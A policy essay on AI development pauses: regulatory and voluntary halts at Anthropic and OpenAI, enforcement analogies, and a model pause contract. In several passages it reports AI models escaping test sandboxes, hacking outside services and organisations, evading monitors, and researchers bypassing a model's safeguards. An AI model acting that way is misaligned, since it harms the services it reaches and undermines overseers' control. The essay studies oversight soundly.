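The halt therefore affected more people than the order covered. According to Anthropic, the government had not barred American citizens from using Fable 5, but the company could not comply without cutting them off too. Calling that part of the shutdown voluntary would be misleading, since Anthropic would presumably have kept serving Americans if it could have identified them.

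The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but publicly disputed how serious the problem was. It said that several less capable models, some from competitors, could find the same software flaws, and that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. If so, the directive kept users from something they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but anyone with Amazon's report could test the claim on those models.

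#### A negotiated return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to the company, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The models returned in stages, as ValuJet had. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

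Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time:

- It would give government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
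- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not say that the government had demanded them in exchange for lifting the controls, and it attached no penalty to breaking them. They most resemble the promises in a confirmatory action letter, because the company knows that the government can issue another order. Unlike the NRC's letters, though, which the regulator writes, the public text came from the company.

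The government ordered this halt, and Anthropic then negotiated the terms for ending it. Breaking the directive would have breached export law. It is less clear what Anthropic had to show before the government would lift the directive. A drug maker under a consent decree has a list of conditions to meet, whereas Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a discovery.

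Users could see that the models had disappeared and come back, but the 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic. The company also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is an odd description of the old safeguards, since their weakness had just led the same government to restrict the product. Different parts of the government may have judged the danger differently, or Anthropic may have summarised the researchers' view generously.

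### GPT-5.6 and the limited release

The government made a milder request of OpenAI, asking it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The restriction ended on 9 July. This was a negotiated halt because OpenAI agreed to delay a wider release that was about to begin, but it was only partial because the partners could use the model from the start.

OpenAI would not have broken the law merely by declining the request. But by the time the restriction ended, the Fable 5 directive had shown that the government could restrict a released model overnight. A developer that had watched this happen to a competitor would put the chance of an order well above zero, which makes agreeing to a request more attractive under the acceptance rule.

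The public could see that GPT-5.6 was not generally available, but had to trust OpenAI and the government on how carefully they had vetted the partners. A limited release can also reach unauthorised users. When Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April and withheld it from the public, one such group got access the same day through a contractor, according to Tech Trenches. A release limited to partners is therefore harder to verify than a complete withdrawal, because outsiders have to know who is using the model as well as whether it is on sale.

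### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Customers notice when a developer withdraws a product, but the developer can stop or restart training without anyone else knowing, because outsiders cannot inspect the data centres it uses.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for some work, including runs in which they could execute code.

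OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that this pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

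OpenAI attributed these measures to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have crossed the critical threshold. It said meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. OpenAI first told the public about the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it as already done. It had made no earlier announcement that outsiders could have held it to.

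#### Eleven days in September

The next pause was broader. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The pause therefore began on 20 September.

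OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already been running for 22 days, and anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have had no reason to think so, whereas people would have known within hours if an airline had returned its planes to service.

OpenAI's stated grounds for restarting were more specific than its reasons for stopping. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and the company fixed what they had found before it resumed. It said the tests had not revealed a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This careful wording does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit.

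Outsiders can confirm a small part of this account. One of the flaws was in widely used software, and its maintainers have released a fix and published a record of the problem, so it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI did serious testing during the autumn.

Two nonprofits that assess AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Their review is evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, but it does not establish that training stopped on 20 September or that the company was ready to resume it on 1 October.

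### Models kept from the public

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. No outside body had ordered the halt, and OpenAI alone will decide whether the model is fit to release.

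Customers can easily check that they cannot buy GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether OpenAI's staff are using it. The same problem arose in August, when Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release a more capable system it called Model 2. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) pointed out that the company had not committed to an internal pause, and thought this could help it reach human-level AI first.

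Withholding a model from customers protects them from its misuse, but it does not necessarily slow the developer's research. It may even help the research, because computers that would have served customers are free for other work. Such a halt should therefore count as a pause in release, and as a pause in development only if the company also restricts its own use of the model.

Anthropic's report on Model 2 is also relevant to when any developer can safely resume. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. If a restart condition depends on tests like these, a model can pass without anyone learning much about what it can do.

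### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic paused some of its training environments in August, after disclosing on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Models practise tasks in these environments during reinforcement learning. As with OpenAI's training pauses, the company made the decision itself, and only its staff could observe the pause.

Anthropic's next halt got much more attention. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. The security work mainly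 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

#### The company's reasons

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WPXI, that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

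The company described a good deal of work to do in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of flaws fixed is little guide to how many remain, but moving experienced staff leaves fewer of them for other projects.

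METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company's overall progress had sped up that much, losing six weeks of work in late 2026 would set it back about as far as losing twelve weeks in late 2025. The actual setback is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models while the next one waits.

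#### What critics say about the dates

The fullest criticism is in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. No one outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

Anthropic's own dates are imprecise. A move from November to January could be anywhere from less than five weeks (November 30 to January 1) to thirteen weeks (November 1 to January 31). "At least six weeks" narrows this range only if one trusts the company's account of its schedule.

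A commenter on LessWrong suggested a more innocent explanation that would undermine the claim just as much. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training, so the next run would have started in January anyway. Another commenter replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly that an employee would expose a sham. With more than 100 people changing jobs, a complete invention would be hard to keep quiet, but few of them would need to know when pretraining would otherwise have begun or why the date moved.

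#### The earlier mention in the prospectus

The delay was already public by 30 November. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. The company warned investors that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same account.

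This is presumably the delay that Amodei later described, although the reports of the prospectus mention only theft and his essay added alignment. Tech Trenches treats the repetition as suspicious because the delay was presented as a business risk before the shares were listed on 19 November and as an example of leadership afterwards.

The prospectus is nevertheless the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed the delay there before November, so the company cannot have invented the story at the end of that month to accompany an essay. Investors can also sue over a false statement in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. But the legal risk comes from misdescribing the delay. It would not stop Anthropic from starting the run early, and it does not show whether the original date was realistic.

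Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The delay is more consistent with that conclusion than it might seem, because stolen weights would hand rivals the company's most valuable asset. A company therefore has reason to improve its security even if it cares nothing about the wider danger. UPS and FedEx may have grounded their MD-11s out of similar self-interest. This motive makes a promise to wait for better security easier to believe than a promise to wait for better alignment, where more of the benefit goes to other people.

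Anthropic's share price does not show what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, but they had known about a delay since October. Tech Trenches also acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close because it was joining several global indexes.

#### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

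The rule still lets staff use the new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. The company decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work. Safety work is often hard to identify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei did not say that anyone would check compliance with the 14 days, record which projects had used the model or publish the record.

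How much the wait slows research depends on how often it applies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models 48 days later. If it finished training a frontier model every 48 days, the two-week wait would be in force about 30 per cent of the time. The wait would slow research much less if most new models did not qualify, or if researchers used the previous model for those two weeks.

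Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who could in principle see whether a rule like this one is being followed. Until someone checks, the only evidence that Anthropic is observing the wait is its own word, as was the case with OpenAI's pauses in training.

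### The five questions applied

In the table, "no direct penalty" means that nobody has a legal claim based on the promise itself if the company resumes early. The company could still break another law by what it does afterwards.

| Halt | Who decided to stop? | What stopped? | What could outsiders check? | Who decides on the restart? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | The government; Anthropic extended the halt to all users | All access to both models | That the models had gone and returned | The government | Breach of export law |
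| GPT-5.6, until 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | Release beyond vetted partners | That the public had no access, but not the vetting | OpenAI, presumably after consulting the government | No direct penalty, but a possible order |
| OpenAI training, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest run for longer | Almost nothing | OpenAI | No direct penalty |
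| OpenAI training, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A software flaw found in testing, but not the pause | OpenAI | No direct penalty |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | OpenAI | Public release | That the model is not on sale, but not its internal use | OpenAI | No direct penalty |
| Anthropic training environments, August | Anthropic | Some of the environments used in training | Almost nothing | Anthropic | No direct penalty |
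| Anthropic pretraining, November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | The disclosure of 26 October, but neither start date | Anthropic | No direct penalty; investors could sue if the prospectus was false |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Almost nothing | Anthropic, through a fixed period it set itself | No direct penalty |

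## How an AI pause promise could be made binding

Nuclear power, drug manufacturing and aviation suggest an argument by analogy for AI:

1. Negotiated halts work in those three industries.
2. They work because an authority can order the halt if the firm refuses, inspectors can see whether the activity has stopped, and someone has defined what must happen before it restarts.
3. AI has equivalents of these things, or could have them.
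4. Negotiated halts could therefore work in AI too.

### How well the analogy holds

Agreed halts can hold. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years under a letter that the NRC could not enforce, and UPS and FedEx parked their MD-11s within three days of the crash. We don't know how often such halts hold, because nobody seems to have counted the broken promises. The NRC is also supposed to send its letters only to licensees it trusts, so its record may not show how less trusted companies would behave.

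A backstop power probably explains why many of the promises were kept, but not all. UPS and FedEx may have stopped mainly out of self-interest, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have reduced accidents at members' own plants but not pollution. A promise needs less legal backing when the firm that made it would bear most of the harm from breaking it. The worst accidents that AI developers warn about would mostly harm people outside their companies.

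AI has only partial equivalents of the tools that make halts binding in other industries. The government showed in June that it could use export controls to force a released model off the market. But those controls govern who may receive a technology, so they may not apply to a training run inside a company's own data centre. Developers also hold no operating licence that an agency could suspend. A few outside evaluators now work inside the companies, but none can order a halt.

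The restart condition is the hardest part to copy. Engineers at Davis-Besse knew what a sound reactor lid looked like, but AI researchers have no agreed test for a safe model. Anthropic has said that its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models.

Pausing training also costs an AI developer less immediate revenue than a shutdown costs a reactor's owner, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. This makes a pause easier to agree to but gives an authority less leverage. The analogy therefore supports a promise to delay a release better than a promise to delay training, because outsiders can see whether a model has been released and the government can back the promise with an order.

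### A public letter with named conditions

The quickest way to strengthen a pause promise would be to copy the confirmatory action letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, could write to a developer and publish the letter, which would name the model, the work that has stopped, the date and the restart condition. Staff could do this within days, without new legislation.

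Nobody could enforce the letter itself, but it would be better than a blog post. Someone other than the company would have written it, so it would be harder for the company to make a vague promise. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, so a developer that falsely told the Center it had stopped training would risk prosecution.

Unlike a reactor operator, an AI developer would have no duty to give notice before abandoning a commitment unless it agreed to that duty in the letter. The letter's force would also depend on what the government could do if the developer broke its promise. A developer that had promised to delay a release would remember what happened to Fable 5, but one that had promised to delay a training run might reasonably think that the government could do little except complain.

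### The FTC and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The FTC did not say then whether it had found any violation. About two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

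Some lawyers and commentators think the FTC could treat a broken safety promise as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described this theory approvingly as a way to let companies write their own commitments while the government keeps some power to punish those that break them.

The theory fits pauses badly, because the FTC could more easily punish a company for lying about a pause than for ending one. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It could probably do this if a company claimed to have withdrawn a dangerous product and had not. But few people decide whether to pay for Claude based on whether Anthropic will start pretraining a different model in January. A company can also announce before it resumes that it has changed its mind, in which case it has misled nobody about what it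 is doing.

A consent order would be stronger. If the FTC has reason to believe that a company broke the law, the two can settle on terms that commonly last 20 years, and the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. Each day of a continuing breach counts separately. If a company resumed training six weeks early and the FTC counted one violation a day, the penalty at $50,000 per violation would be $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The total can be far larger when the FTC counts a separate violation for each customer. Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

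Facebook's seven years also show how slow this route can be. The FTC cannot turn a careful company's pause into an order either, because it first needs a suspected violation to settle.

### Commitments under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the NRC's confirmatory order. It lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making such a request, the Commission's staff may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by its own decision.

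No court has to approve the decision. A company that failed to comply with a measure under Article 93 could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

The Commission could not act immediately, though, because it needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk. The Act also sets no deadline for the talks. The Commission's backstop concerns the European market, and Article 93 does not mention ordering an American company to stop a training run in Texas, although a company that wants to keep selling in Europe might offer to pause one. For a model already on sale in Europe, Article 93 is the best legal tool available.

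### Published frameworks under state law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that wrote a pause commitment into its framework and then ignored it would be breaking state law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework.

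Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. By the rule for keeping promises, even a company certain to be caught would be deterred only if resuming early were worth less than $1 million to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets officials stop a training run in the days after a breach.

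A company can also choose which of its promises are covered by the law. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the policy may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. And a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change, so it could drop a pause commitment before telling the public.

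These laws still make a pause commitment more binding than one made only in a blog post. They would be much more useful if amended to require notice before a company weakens its framework and to tie the penalty to the company's revenue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

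The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the one-page text. Each company promises to:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of making sure the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
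- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed.

None of these is a promise to stop anything. A company could find a serious fault, report it to its board and keep training while it looked for a remedy. The accord is not legally enforceable and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also lets the companies choose their auditors and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

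The Cato Institute instead worried that the accord says too little about what the government may do. Nobody knows which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a company that failed an audit would face an FTC lawsuit or an export ban. A drug maker under a consent decree, by contrast, knows who will judge it and roughly what each breach will cost.

The accord could be extended to include a pause commitment. Its signatories agreed to meet to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the government may later turn the accord's steps into law. If the companies added a fifth promise, to stop when an auditor finds a specified kind of failure, compliance could be checked partly through the measures in the first four.

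### Embedded evaluators

All these routes depend on someone finding out that a developer has resumed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to every leading AI company. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

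Anthropic let in the first such team in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If Anthropic removes something, METR may say so publicly and say whether it agrees with the removal.

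METR was then the only organisation with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish freely, while those at the lowest carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

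An earlier project shows why these terms matter. METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under a separate arrangement that let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

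That is a fair reason for hiding how a company trains its models, but not for hiding whether a training run has begun. An evaluator could confirm a pause in one sentence without revealing any training methods. To do so honestly, the evaluator would need to see what all the company's computers were doing, including rented ones. The agreement would also have to define which training runs it covers. Anthropic has continued smaller research projects during its current delay, and without a size limit a company could keep calling a run "small" as it grew.

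OpenAI's arrangements look weaker. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

The comparison with banks also makes both companies look more closely supervised than they are. Bank supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in and could presumably ask to leave. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that until companies settle and publish their commitments, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found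 rare agreement on safety*. Embedded evaluators can act as inspectors, but someone else has to be able to enforce the companies' commitments.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress supply one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarizes his five principles in full. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training, internally using or releasing a new frontier model. They would also have to accept embedded evaluators, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine their models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, an authority could block its release, internal use or training, a backstop power close to what the NRC has over reactors.

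The other two parts of the plan concern when a company may continue. One is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the authority could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts this with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on its own.

The difference is larger than it looks. Suppose a company finishes a qualifying model every 48 days, the gap between Anthropic's releases this autumn:

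| Length of wait | Days in each 48 when researchers can use the newest model | What they use on the other days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 34 | The previous model |
| 60 days | 0 | The previous model for 36 days; the one before it for 12 |
| 90 days | 0 | The previous model for 6 days; the one before it for 42 |

A 14-day wait would be a short interruption. A 60-day wait would keep the company's researchers at least one model behind at all times, and a 90-day wait would usually keep them two behind.

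A waiting period is very useful because anyone can tell when it ends. But it can end before anyone has learned whether the model is safe, so the power to extend it matters.

A capability threshold, by contrast, stops a company only when its model reaches a level that somebody considers dangerous. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or use of a model that reaches such a level without matching improvements in safety. The think tank IFP proposes a similar "if-then" rule for AI systems that carry out AI research. It would identify in advance which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and have companies redirect resources only once they crossed a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed.

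A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Nobody yet knows how to measure that gap, so such limits would be difficult to write into an enforceable agreement.

A threshold is better targeted than a wait, but only if its test works. If the test misses a dangerous ability, the company never has to stop. A sensible rule would combine the two, with a minimum wait that starts automatically and named tests that the company must pass before it resumes.

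Congress has not agreed to any of this. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and may try to pass a law, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

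### Pauses agreed between rivals

A developer that fears losing its lead might pause if its rivals paused too. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could be illegal under American antitrust law.

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output. A joint promise to slow AI development could look like such an agreement, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it.

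The Supreme Court rejected a version of the safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A professional body had stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could argue that they would be limiting a danger from the product itself rather than keeping up their fees, but they would be taking a considerable risk, because people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

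The legal risk depends a good deal on the form of the agreement. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. A company can admit embedded evaluators without any agreement with a competitor. An offer to pause only if named rivals do the same, like the one Anthropic made in June, is riskier because it invites those rivals to agree.

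The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint research antitrust protection, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial. Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Congress could also specifically exempt safety pauses. Altman, however, said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He has a point, since exempt companies could agree on terms that suited them and burdened everyone else. A waiting period set by law would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with their rivals. It would also mean that no company had to stop alone.

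Until such a law exists, the government could negotiate a separate agreement with each developer. The companies should not use those talks to coordinate with each other, and each pause should remain in force even if no rival signs an agreement.

### Objections and replies

#### Rivals abroad

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if all the time were lost, and several such delays could use up the rest. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the international cooperation that a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic" at present.

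Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as chip export controls. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. A paused company also loses less than the full six weeks because it can continue other work. Foreign competition is a serious objection to stopping indefinitely and alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that must end within a few weeks.

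#### Capture by large firms

Gomez's complaint goes beyond antitrust. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were already unhappy in August, when officials met the largest companies to discuss rules for frontier models and kept the results private. The Cato Institute makes the same criticism of the accord, because companies that took no part in it may eventually have to follow standards its signatories devise.

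This is a good reason to publish every pause agreement and to apply general rules only to companies near the frontier. It is a weaker argument against an agreement that binds only the company that signs it, since a promise by OpenAI not to start a training run puts no burden on Cohere.

#### Regulators' competence

Tabassi also warned that regulation will be weaker unless researchers develop scientifically valid ways to test AI models. Officials who cannot measure a danger may stop harmless work or approve something dangerous. The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards suggests that even experts may disagree.

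But officials don't need to settle what makes a model safe to check whether a cluster of computers is running a large training job. That is a question of fact, like whether the operators at Peach Bottom were asleep. A government with modest expertise could therefore enforce a stop quite well, even if it needed outside help to decide whether to allow a restart.

#### The case for staying voluntary

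Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules written too early could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He compared companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which its makers release, learn from and improve. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its commitment and whether it eventually answers the questions it left open, rather than complain that the commitment is vague. The Cato Institute likewise prefers voluntary commitments because companies can adapt them as AI changes.

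Karnofsky was right that nobody could have written good detailed rules in 2024, and nobody can be sure of doing so now. But his approach depends on companies tightening their commitments as they learn, and companies can also loosen them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. An agreement could let the company propose new terms but require it to keep the current ones until it had given public notice and the other party had agreed to the change.

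### A specimen agreement

The sample contract below is between a developer, "the Company", and the Department of Commerce. It would not need a new regulator, assuming the department has the authority to sign it. The pause concerns the theft of model weights because outside testers can try to steal them and report whether they succeeded, and alignment has no comparable test.

The Company deposits money with a trustee in advance, so the department does not have to sue to collect it. Suppose that training early is worth $10 million a day to the Company and that the evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. To deter a breach, the damages then have to exceed about $11.1 million a day, and the specimen sets them at $15 million. American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of reasonably estimating the loss, so the parties would need to record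 how they arrived at the figure. The specimen also bars the Company from using anything it trained in breach, which reduces what it could gain.

**Agreement to pause the training of Model X**

1. **Who decided to stop?** The Company offers this pause and the Department accepts it. The pause does not depend on what any other developer does.
2. **What exactly stops?** From 1 March the Company will not pretrain Model X or start any other training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on computers that it owns or rents. It will not split a run to stay below the limit. It may continue smaller runs, safety and security work, and sales of its existing models.
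3. **Who checks?** An independent evaluator, whom both parties have approved, may see the records of every computing cluster at any time. Each week the evaluator will publish a statement that the pause is holding or is not, which the Company may not edit or delay. The evaluator will report a suspected breach to the Department within 24 hours. The Company's chief executive will certify compliance to the Department in writing every month.
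4. **Who decides on the restart?** The Department does, after at least 60 days. The Company must show that two outside teams have each spent 20 days trying to copy a test set of weights and have failed, and that it has repaired every serious flaw they found. The Department will answer within 14 days of receiving this evidence and will publish its reasons. If it does not answer, the Company may restart after seven days' public notice. The pause ends after 180 days in any case, unless the Department has obtained a legal order extending it.
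5. **What follows a breach?** The Company will stop again within 24 hours and will not use any model that it trained in breach until it has met the restart condition. The trustee will pay the Department $15 million for each day of the breach, from $900 million that the Company has deposited. The Company may dispute the payment in court afterwards. Neither party may change these terms without the other's written consent, and no change takes effect until seven days after they have published it.
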